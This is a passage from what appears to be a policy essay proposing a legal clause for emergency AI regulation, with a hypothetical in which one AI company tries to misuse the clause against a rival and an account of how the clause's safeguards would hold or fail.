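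9. The regulator may loosen a rule in the same way if the board finds that the rule itself is causing serious harm.
10. An outside auditor must report within six months of the rule's end on whether the evidence was sound and the safeguard worked.

The 270-day limit may be too short for writing a difficult permanent rule, but a longer limit would give the regulator less reason to start.

### One misuse

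Suppose Alder already checks its customers' passports, and its competitor Birch has publicly criticised the government. Alder's chief executive privately tells the head of the regulator that Birch's model can attack water plants, and suggests an emergency rule requiring passport checks. The head of the regulator dislikes Birch and is happy to help.

Under the clause, the regulator cannot act on a private conversation. The board must publish Alder's interest and have an independent team run the tests. If Birch's model fails to attack the simulated plant, and no other competitor's model is likely to gain the ability soon, the board cannot make the finding. Suppose instead that both companies' models succeed and the board votes four to three for a finding. The danger is then real, even though Alder reported it for selfish reasons. The regulator can require developers to keep strangers from getting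 help with such attacks, but she can't require passport checks, so Birch may use a cheaper method.

She might then add a ban on any developer that did not check its customers' identities before January, knowing that only Birch fits that description. Birch sues and points out that the board made no finding about January. A judge could suspend the ban within 14 days and leave the rest of the rule in force. If the regulator wants to renew the rule after 90 days, at least one member who voted against the finding must vote for renewal.

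Birch could still lose two weeks of business. The clause would also fail if the independent team unknowingly used a faulty simulation that Alder had designed, or if the president had filled the board with loyalists. And the government could ignore the clause and punish Birch under procurement or export law, as it did with Anthropic. Congress could make the clause the only route for restrictions based on such dangers, as the FRONTIER Act's drafters tried to do. But the government must remain free to choose its suppliers, so Birch might still have to prove in court that a cancelled contract was a punishment.
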